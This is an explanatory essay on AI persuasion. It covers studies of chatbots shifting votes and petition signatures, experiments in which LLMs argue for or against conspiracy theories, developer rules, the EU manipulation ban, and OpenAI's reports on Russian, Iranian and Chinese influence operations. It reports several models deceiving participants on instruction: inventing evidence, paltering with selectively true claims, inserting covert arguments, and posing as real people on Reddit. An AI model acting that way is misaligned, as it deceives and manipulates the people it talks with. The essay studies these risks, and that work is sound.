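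These findings suggest, but don't prove, that facts aren't always what persuades people. The ratings measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the chatbot made. A chatbot may also be more likely to suggest calling a representative when the person has already been persuaded, which would make the suggestion a result of persuasion rather than a cause. It seems safest to conclude that packing in facts often helps, but how much depends on the model and what it would have done otherwise.

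Many voters have firm opinions of presidential candidates, which makes those opinions harder to change than views on most policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a scale of candidate preference, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Arguments based on facts worked better than discussion of personality, according to a Scimex press release, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* The chatbots sometimes got those facts wrong, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful.

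### From opinions to actions

Campaigns and charities usually want people to act, for example by voting, signing a petition or giving money. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had LLMs ask people to support one of eight real British petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as a signatory, a person had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. The conversations increased the share of people who signed, by the 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points reported earlier. They also raised slightly more money for the organisations, about 8 pence per person in the first study.

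The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 set-ups in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. By the standard formula, these results are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first study and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The studies found no sign of a link, but they compared too few versions to rule out a fairly strong one.

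The results for individual strategies are better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act added 21.2 points, and letting the model choose among all the methods added 23.7. How much people felt they had learned correlated closely with changes in opinion but not with signing. Even the weakest strategy worked well, though, so getting someone to talk to the chatbot at all may matter more than what it says.

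In the contest between AI and the professional canvassers, participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 in earlier years. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the model to explain what donations achieve, so facts may help when they concern the action itself. But signing a petition takes little effort and the donations were small, so these results don't show that a chatbot could get someone to change their vote or take a real risk.

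### How long the effects last

In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 study, about 57% of the chatbots' effect remained after five weeks. The contest with debaters and canvassers had the longest follow-up. After five to ten months, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

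An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come only from participants being polite to the researchers. But it does fade, so a campaign that held its conversations in the spring would lose most of the benefit by an autumn election unless it kept talking to the same people.

### Voters do not have to listen

The strongest reason to doubt that these results carry over to elections is that researchers pay people to take part. A message can persuade people only if they receive it and accept it, and the experiments ensure that they receive it. The disinformation researcher Ethan Porter told The Spokesman-Review that, outside experiments, it will be difficult to get people to talk to such chatbots at all.

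Velez and colleagues' eight-week field experiment shows how much difference this makes. Their chatbot was supposed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen, the subject never came up for four in ten users. Politics in general is rare in such conversations. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

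The covert arguments were weak as well as rare. They shifted the opinions of people who received them by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation on the subject. They were also shorter, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments, but their opinions shifted no further. Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. A company could push harder, or train its model for persuasion instead of relying on instructions, but then more users might notice.

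An openly political chatbot has to attract its own audience, and in 2025 Chen and colleagues estimated what that would cost. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, then repeated the test with a $1 reward. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They compared these options with a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance of persuading that person.

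| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends almost entirely on the third column. In the experiments, the video advertisement and the chatbot each had an effect of about 5 points a month later. Chen and colleagues assumed that all of the chatbot's effect would carry over to real life, but only 1% of the advertisement's, which was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they had consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would make the advertisement's effect 0.7 points and its cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far below the chatbot's. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot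 would raise its cost to between about $340 and $530. Someone who clicks on an invitation to chat is probably more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start, so more of the chatbot's effect may carry over, but nobody knows how much more.

Reaching enough people is also difficult. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the reward, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would yield about 57,000 votes. Prolific's entire American membership would yield about 5,500.

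### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

During the 2026 midterm elections, some American campaigns tried to get around this problem by having chatbots text voters first. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes LLMs that are given campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns use them to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change their minds. Users included Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

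That spring, voters in Wisconsin had received texts from a "virtual assistant" offering to answer questions about Chris Taylor, a candidate for the state's Supreme Court. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, the group Defend Our Courts created the assistant with the company Convos and aimed it at voters identified as undecided. Taylor won, but without a comparison group, her victory is no evidence that the texts worked.

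According to OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which supplies such texts, said that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation per 100 texts, close to the rate for the Meta advertisement. He said that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At one conversation per 100 texts, a million texts would produce 10,000 conversations. If each had the full lasting effect of 5 points, they would persuade about 500 voters, which could decide a close local race but would rarely matter in a large one.

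The estimate may be too high, since many of these conversations will be much shorter than those in the experiments. Ordinary campaign texts have only a slight effect on turnout, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026). But the estimate counts only persuaded voters, and the chatbots also collect information about what each voter wants, which campaigns can use in later messages, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). People who answer a candidate's text may well already be sympathetic, as were most of the people the chatbots moved to act in the petition experiments. Campaigns may therefore find chatbots more useful for mobilising supporters than for converting opponents.

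## Deception: persuading people of false things

A chatbot that argues for something false might be less convincing than one that argues for the truth. Researchers have had good reasons both to expect this and to doubt it.

The hopeful view is that people can tell strong arguments from weak ones, as Petty and colleagues' students did when the exam would affect them, and that the truth usually has the stronger arguments. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that talking with an LLM reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%. The effect lasted at least two months and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Rand told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview carried by To Vima, that conspiracy theories are "particularly vulnerable to evidence" because most of them are so implausible. The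 LLM only argued against the theories, so the experiment didn't test whether it could also persuade people to believe them.

The pessimistic view is that listeners can judge whether a claim would support a conclusion if true, but not whether it is true. Few people look things up during a conversation, and participants in the contest between AI and elite debaters showed almost no sign of noticing inaccurate claims. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many apparent facts, they should be able to persuade people of either side of a question.

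### Arguing both sides of a conspiracy theory

Costello and colleagues compared the two predictions in 2026, in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, explained why they half believed it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned those who answered between 25 and 75 to talk with an LLM that argued either for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the LLM's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Participants typically sent four or five messages, then rated their confidence again.

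The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o with its safeguards, and the sizes of the two effects again did not clearly differ. In both experiments, participants who heard the case for the theory rated the arguments as stronger and the AI as more informative and collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more.

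None of the experiments had a control group that received no persuasion. Because people were randomly assigned, the 25.7-point gap between the two groups must come from what the LLM argued, but the claim that it was equally effective in both directions is less certain. If people drifted two points towards belief just from thinking about the theory, the true effects would be 11.6 points for promoting it and 14.1 for debunking it. The results are good evidence that truth doesn't have a large advantage in persuasion, but they don't rule out a small one.

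Debunking had two other advantages: it produced more very large changes of belief, such as shifts of 40 points or more, and it could reverse the effects of deception. Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory learned afterwards that the AI might have made things up. They then talked with a second chatbot, which had access to the whole conversation and rebutted the false claims one by one. People typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But outside an experiment, people who have been deceived rarely get a tailored rebuttal a few minutes later.

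### Telling the model to be truthful

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, reducing belief by 11.0 points. Promoting a conspiracy theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, about a third of the effect in the first experiment.

There were two reasons for the drop. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not do so. Often it began to set out accurate information and ended up arguing the other way, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points on average. When the model did promote the theory, it had 57% of the effect of the version without safeguards, or about 7.8 points. Together these figures give

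0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5 points,

which matches the overall result. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the conversations in which the model failed to argue its side. By this arithmetic, those conversations account for about 3 of the 9 points lost, and weaker arguments account for the other 6.

The comparison is between separate experiments, and participants in the third were about 11 years younger on average. But they don't seem to have been harder to persuade in general, because debunking still worked on them.

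The remaining effect came largely from paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are each true. Someone who wants to suggest that the American government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 can truthfully say that in 1962 the country's military chiefs proposed staging attacks and blaming Cuba. The listener may not learn that President Kennedy's administration rejected the proposal, or consider that the proposal is not evidence about 2001. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o paltered by picking out suggestive facts, leaving out context, and placing true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion.

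Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, was common even when the model was free to lie. In the first three experiments, most of the claims it made in support of conspiracy theories were accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the two experiments where the model could make things up, and by 5.1 points in the one where it could not. Fact-checkers usually judge one claim at a time, so they may miss an argument that misleads even though each of its claims is accurate.

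### Four leading models

The fourth experiment compared four of the most advanced models of the time, each with its developer's normal safeguards. As in the first two experiments, the instructions allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told them to promote a conspiracy theory. A claim counts as false if the fact-checking software scored it below 40 out of 100.

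| Model | Conversations in which it promoted the theory | Claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When Claude, Grok and Gemini argued against a theory, they reduced belief by 17.1, 18.5 and 25.3 points respectively. Gemini was better at debunking, while Claude was somewhat better at promoting. Claude also had the largest effect of the three when promoting theories, although it used far fewer falsehoods. This fits the earlier evidence that false claims persuade no better than true ones, but it does not show that lying is useless, because the models differ in many ways.

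GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow its instructions to mislead people. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly declined in another 15.6%, and the people it was supposed to mislead ended up believing the theory less. A highly capable model can therefore resist instructions to deceive, even when they come from the person or company that set up the chatbot. The experiment did not establish what in GPT-5.2's training caused this resistance. One resistant model also does not protect the public, because a propagandist can use a different one.

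### Private belief and public posts

People who come to believe something false may also spread it. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion of people who would post in support of the theory by 23.9 percentage points, and raised the proportion who would post against it by 22.2 points.

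Promoting the theories had much less effect. The share of people who would post in support rose by 8.8 percentage points after they talked with Claude and by 8.5 points after they talked with Grok, though neither rise quite reached statistical significance. The share rose by about 4 points with Gemini, which could easily be due to chance, and fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2.

Claude, Grok and Gemini moved belief about as far in one direction as in the other, so the amount people changed their minds can't explain the difference. Debunking made people less willing to spread a theory even when it had not reduced their belief in it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can damage their reputation. If so, chatbots may help rumours spread less than the changes in belief suggest, although nobody in the experiment actually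 published anything. A lie can also do harm without being shared, for example by leading someone to skip a vaccination.

### Who was easiest to move

The researchers pooled the four experiments to find characteristics that predicted how far the AI could move someone. They measured this as a swing, the difference between a person's expected change after hearing the case for a theory and after hearing the case against it. The estimated swing averaged 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter.

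Of people's personal characteristics, their attitudes towards AI best predicted how much they were swayed. Each additional standard deviation of trust in AI went with a swing 5.4 points wider, so people who trusted AI were easier both to mislead and to correct. More frequent use of AI went with a narrower swing, by 4.2 points per standard deviation. Frequent users may have learned that chatbots make mistakes, or they may differ from other people in some way the researchers did not measure. More educated people were slightly more resistant. Age, race, religiosity and political views made no reliable difference.

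The size of the swing also varied by topic. Beliefs about 11 September swung by 38.7 points, and beliefs about a cover-up at Area 51, the American air base famous for rumours about aliens, by 18.3.

All of these people were undecided at first, so the experiments don't show whether an LLM can persuade someone who rejects a conspiracy theory to believe it, or strengthen the belief of someone already convinced.

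### The developers' own rules

Telling a chatbot to be truthful only helps if whoever writes its instructions wants it to be truthful. Propagandists will leave that instruction out, so limits on deception have to come from the company that trains the model or from the law.

The main AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they look for before releasing a model, and rules for what the model should and shouldn't do. OpenAI's safety framework used to include persuasion, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it, leaving the problem to the company's rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

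Manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons such as chemical and biological ones, and loss of control over a model. It sets three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach to this risk "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

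The same persuasive text can be a fair contribution to a debate or part of a covert campaign, depending on who sends it out and under what name, and a test before release cannot show which it will be. Such a test can show whether a model will invent evidence for a conspiracy theory when told to, and the four models in Costello and colleagues' experiment differed greatly in this.

Google DeepMind does have a threshold, which it announced in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the threshold exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe, large-scale harm is reasonably likely to result. The company would then have to document a case that its safeguards were adequate before releasing the model publicly. The definition contains no numbers,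 so an outsider can't tell whether a shift of 20 points in ten minutes would come close to the threshold.

The framework also recommends protecting such a model against theft at the same level as models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but at a lower level than models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Google DeepMind doesn't recommend a higher level because it considers manipulation relatively slow to do damage and thinks society can defend itself against it. To test for the ability to manipulate people, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigns human participants to an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, an AI without such instructions, or material that involves no AI. It measures how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it.

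The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave, forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. Neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can switch this rule off. The model may write a persuasive speech for a general audience. But if a user describes himself and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate, the model should offer general arguments without tailoring them to him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be its target.

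This applies the firmest rule to the technique with the weakest evidence of extra persuasive power. Personal information added very little in Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* experiments, so a chatbot restricted to general arguments would be nearly as persuasive. The ban can still be justified because playing on someone's insecurities is objectionable whether or not it works better. Under the Model Spec, models should also present matters objectively and not pursue an agenda of their own, but objectivity is a default that a business can change for its own chatbot.

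Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) comes closest to banning paltering. It tells Claude never to create false impressions, including through "technically true statements" or selective emphasis, and not to use persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases. Persuasive essays and role-play that the user requests are exempt, because both sides know Claude is not giving its own opinion. Businesses that build on Claude may give it another name and personality, but may not have it give users false information that could deceive them.

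Claude Opus 4.6 still promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to, and two in five of its claims were false. The exemption for persuasive essays does not fit this case well, because the participants had not asked for a one-sided argument and had only a general warning that some information might be inaccurate.

OpenAI has a similar problem to Anthropic, and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its rules, the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's, but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. In the study's main measure, a company's own model judges the answers, which may inflate the scores.

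### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act goes further than company policy by making some manipulation illegal. Article 5(1)(a) covers selling, providing or using AI that influences people through subliminal techniques, which they do not consciously notice, or through "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (quoted in Inside Privacy). The European Commission originally proposed covering only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

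The law bans a system that uses manipulative techniques only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. As the law firm Arthur Cox points out, a system must meet all of these conditions to fall under the ban. Because the law covers effects as well as aims, a company can break it without intending to manipulate anyone.

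The ban leaves out a lot, as the chatbots in Costello and colleagues' experiments show. A company that offered one to the European public would clearly be using deceptive techniques. But the ban covers changes in behaviour, and the chatbots changed people's beliefs while hardly affecting what they were willing to post. It would also be hard to show that someone who becomes readier to believe in a cover-up at Area 51 has suffered or caused significant harm. The ban fits a chatbot that talks a patient out of necessary treatment much better than one that misleads millions of people slightly. With paltering, a regulator would also have to show that a collection of true statements amounted to a deceptive technique.

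The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the Act's prohibitions (European Audiovisual Observatory, *Prohibited AI practices*). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says the Act's general exceptions, including the one for national security, also apply to the ban. An influence operation that a government runs purely for national security could therefore fall outside the ban. A European regulator is also unlikely to deter a foreign agency that hides its involvement.

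## Propaganda: invented experts, planted articles and apparent consensus

Few readers can check a claim about a distant war or an electricity market themselves, so they judge it by who is making it, whether they have heard it before and how many other people seem to agree. Propagandists faked these cues long before generative AI existed, and psychologists have measured their effects since the 1940s.

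### Credible sources and the sleeper effect

Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students articles on four subjects and varied the source they named for each. The same article on whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine was attributed either to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the development of the atomic bomb, or to *Pravda*, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party. Across the four subjects, the share of opinions that moved towards the article exceeded the share that moved away by 23.0 percentage points when students trusted the source, and by 6.6 points when they did not. The source made no difference to how many of the facts students learned.

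Four weeks later the gap had closed. The net change was about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Students seemed to remember what they had read but no longer connected it with who had written it. When Kelman and Hovland reminded people of the source in a later experiment, the gap returned.

The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in the influence of a message that people at first distrusted. It proved hard to reproduce, and Gillig and Greenwald failed to find it in seven experiments they reported in 1974. Kumkale and Albarracín's 2004 review found that it does occur, mainly when the arguments are strong and people learn that the source is unreliable only after reading the message. People have usually read a propaganda outlet's articles before someone exposes it.

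The same results suggest that an invented expert gives a propagandist only a temporary advantage with ordinary readers, since the influence of the trusted sources also faded. An invented expert may be more useful with an editor, who decides quickly whether to publish an article.

### Repetition and apparent agreement

People are also more likely to believe a statement they have seen or heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977. On three occasions, two weeks apart, they gave students 60 plausible statements, some true and some false, and asked them to rate how sure they were that each was true, on a scale of 1 to 7. The average rating of the 20 statements that appeared every time rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7, while ratings of the statements that appeared only once stayed level.

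The usual explanation for why repetition makes a statement more believable is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. Knowing the facts gives limited protection against this effect. In a 2015 study by Fazio and colleagues, repetition made people more likely to accept statements that contradicted facts they knew.

*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), a larger and more modern test, analysed 567 people. On average, they rated statements they had seen before 4.52 out of 7 for truth and new ones 4.14, a difference equivalent to about 6 points on a scale of 0 to 100. On the seven-point scale, the difference was about 0.7 points when people saw the statements again immediately and about 0.1 after a month. A propagandist who relies on repetition therefore has to keep reaching the same people.

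Apparent agreement works similarly. The psychologist Robert Cialdini used the term "social proof" for people's habit of taking what others do or think as evidence of what is right. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested it on a social news website by giving randomly chosen comments a single fake "up" vote. The next reader was 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and the comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. Fake "down" votes had no lasting effect because other readers cancelled them out.

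Agreement is good evidence only if people reached their views independently. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, five independent reports multiply the odds that the claim is true by

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243,

while five copies of one report multiply them by only 3. People often miss the difference. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil found that readers were about as confident in a claim when several articles relied on a single original source as when each article had its own.

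Posting the same message from hundreds of accounts is an easy way to imitate a crowd, but readers and platforms can notice the identical wording. An LLM can instead rewrite the message hundreds of times. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* tested both methods on 1,200 Americans, using messages from real disinformation campaigns. The paraphrased versions made people think more of the public agreed with the campaign's story, but the identical copies did not. The two methods hardly differed on most other measures, including belief. Varied wording may therefore do more to make a view look popular than to make it convincing.

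### The institute in Israel

The International Burke Institute described itself as an "expert community" in Israel. Its website, registered in February 2025, listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) linked the institute's promotion to a group of ChatGPT users who were very likely in Russia.

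They mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts that advertised the institute's articles and appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They also had it write replies to real Substack users, usually ending with a request to follow the institute. They told it to remove any sign that they were Russian. One of them produced German posts attacking Ukraine and the German government, and another had ChatGPT design logos for a dozen Telegram channels.

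OpenAI's models did not write the website itself. Investigators checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One came from the Migration Policy Institute in Washington, but the website credited it to an Australian professor of food chemistry. Other text seems to have been machine-translated from a Slavic language. It called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. One of the listed authors did not know that the website was using her name until Fortune (2026) contacted her. Some of the other experts had died before the institute was founded.

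Copying real scholarship has an advantage over inventing it because a visitor who opens an article finds competent work and may assume that the index beside it meets the same standard. AI wrote the advertisements for this source, whose credibility was forged.

Few people seem to have noticed the posts, which typically received few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure that Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company. Category One material stays on a single platform, and nobody outside the operation picks it up. Category Three material appears on several platforms and shows some signs of reaching real audiences. At Category Four it gets into established media, at Five well-known people repeat it, and at Six it leads to a policy change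 or a call for violence.

### The research centre and the seven journalists

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that had gone further. The Russian one ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that real people recruited in the region produced most of the center's published research and apparently believed their employer was genuine. Researchers who work in good faith are more convincing than a chatbot, and they can't expose an operation they don't know about.

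The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. A smaller part of the work was forgery, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, one clip imitated Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off the water in La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

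The hoax that spread furthest may have required only a false email address. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told Peruvian schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school did so. A Polish website picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's supporters from Poland, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the highest rating it had given.

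The Iranian operation invented seven journalists. Its staff used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write emails pitching them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. At least 21 appeared in Middle East Monitor, a British website. Others appeared in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can post without review. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which few people liked or answered. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

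The articles were the operation's main success, and AI probably helped more here than in the Russian case. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian team would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would accept. Once their articles were published, the invented journalists also had published work to show the next editor.

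It is much less clear how many people read the articles. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, but Facebook may not have shown each article to all of them. The articles often drew few comments or reactions.

### Imitating a crowd

The operations that OpenAI exposed in June were cruder. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that were probably in China. One posed as ordinary Americans complaining that AI data centres were raising their electricity bills. Its operators generated short comments and comic strips, then posted them on X beside links to genuine news stories. They probably worked for a private technology company whose clients included provincial governments. The other group attacked American tariffs and technology policy. One of its members called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese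 term for commenters who are instructed to flood a website.

The first group used ChatGPT to write comments, edit internal reports and write code for automating logins to several platforms. The group's members did the planning and chose the targets themselves. One of the reports described a plan to give fake Facebook users believable daily lives and have them interact with one another so that they would seem like a natural community.

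Hardly anyone responded. OpenAI rated the activity Category One and found no sign that the messages had spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Repetition and social proof can only influence people who see the comments.

Exposing the campaign may influence the debate over data centres more than its comments did. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected the findings to encourage claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were behind the opposition. A few ignored posts do not make that true, and many Americans sincerely object to data centres. OpenAI also has an interest in the debate because it needs data centres.

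### What the cases can show

OpenAI judged that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The record supports this. A false think tank needs a website, plausible staff and someone to quote it, and AI supplied only part of that. Earlier operations also used similar methods. In 2020 a Russian group posed as an independent news outlet and recruited real writers.

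OpenAI also found that operations that place material in established media reach more people than those that depend on fake accounts. This seems likely, but if reach is measured on the Breakout Scale, the finding is partly true by definition, because an operation gets to Category Four by appearing in established media. The scale also doesn't measure whether people believe the material. One politician who already detested Bandera was enough to raise the Peruvian hoax to Category Five, and there is no evidence that the hoax changed anyone's mind about Ukraine.

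Operators often exaggerate their achievements, and OpenAI found that the Russians had claimed credit for events they did not cause. Outsiders can be fooled too. In 2024 OpenAI rated an operation Category Three largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites, but later research, including work by the French agency that tracks foreign interference, VIGINUM, found that the partnerships were probably fictional.

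The largest gap is that OpenAI reports only the operations it detected among its own users, and anyone can run a freely available model on their own computer instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one operation that ChatGPT refused to help plan and that someone apparently then launched without it. People who ask an American company's chatbot to write up their secret work may also be unusually careless. When OpenAI published its first such report in 2024, the researcher Josh Goldstein warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into it. Although the reports are good evidence of what some propagandists do with AI, they are a poor guide to how much AI propaganda there is.

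### Tests of AI-written propaganda

Experiments can measure the effect of propaganda on the people who read it. Goldstein and colleagues did this in 2024, in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, with 8,221 Americans. They took six articles from real covert campaigns, most of them Russian or Iranian, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write articles making the same points. Among people who read nothing, 24.4% agreed with the claims. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's versions. The machine therefore achieved

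(43.5 − 24.4) ÷ (47.4 − 24.4) ≈ 83%

of the human effect with no help. When a person improved the instructions or discarded poor drafts, it could match the originals.

The shifts are large partly because most people had no firm opinion on the claims, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised money for a wall on the Mexican border, and partly because the researchers asked for people's views right after they read an article. Even so, a model that is long obsolete could already write propaganda about as well as professionals, so better writing since then can have made AI propaganda only somewhat more persuasive.

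*Generative propaganda* studied a real website with ties to Russia before and after it began using generative AI. After the change, the site published more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as more money or staff, but a propagandist would benefit from producing more articles without making them less persuasive. The experiment did not measure whether more people visited the site.

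### The covert experiment on Reddit

A team at the University of Zurich tested LLMs on people who did not know they were taking part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team ran more than 30 automated accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For each reply, the system wrote 16 drafts, and another model picked the best. For some replies, the system first guessed the poster's sex, age, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. The accounts claimed to be, among others, a trauma counsellor and a rape survivor. The team told the forum's moderators only after it had finished. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers did not formally publish their results.

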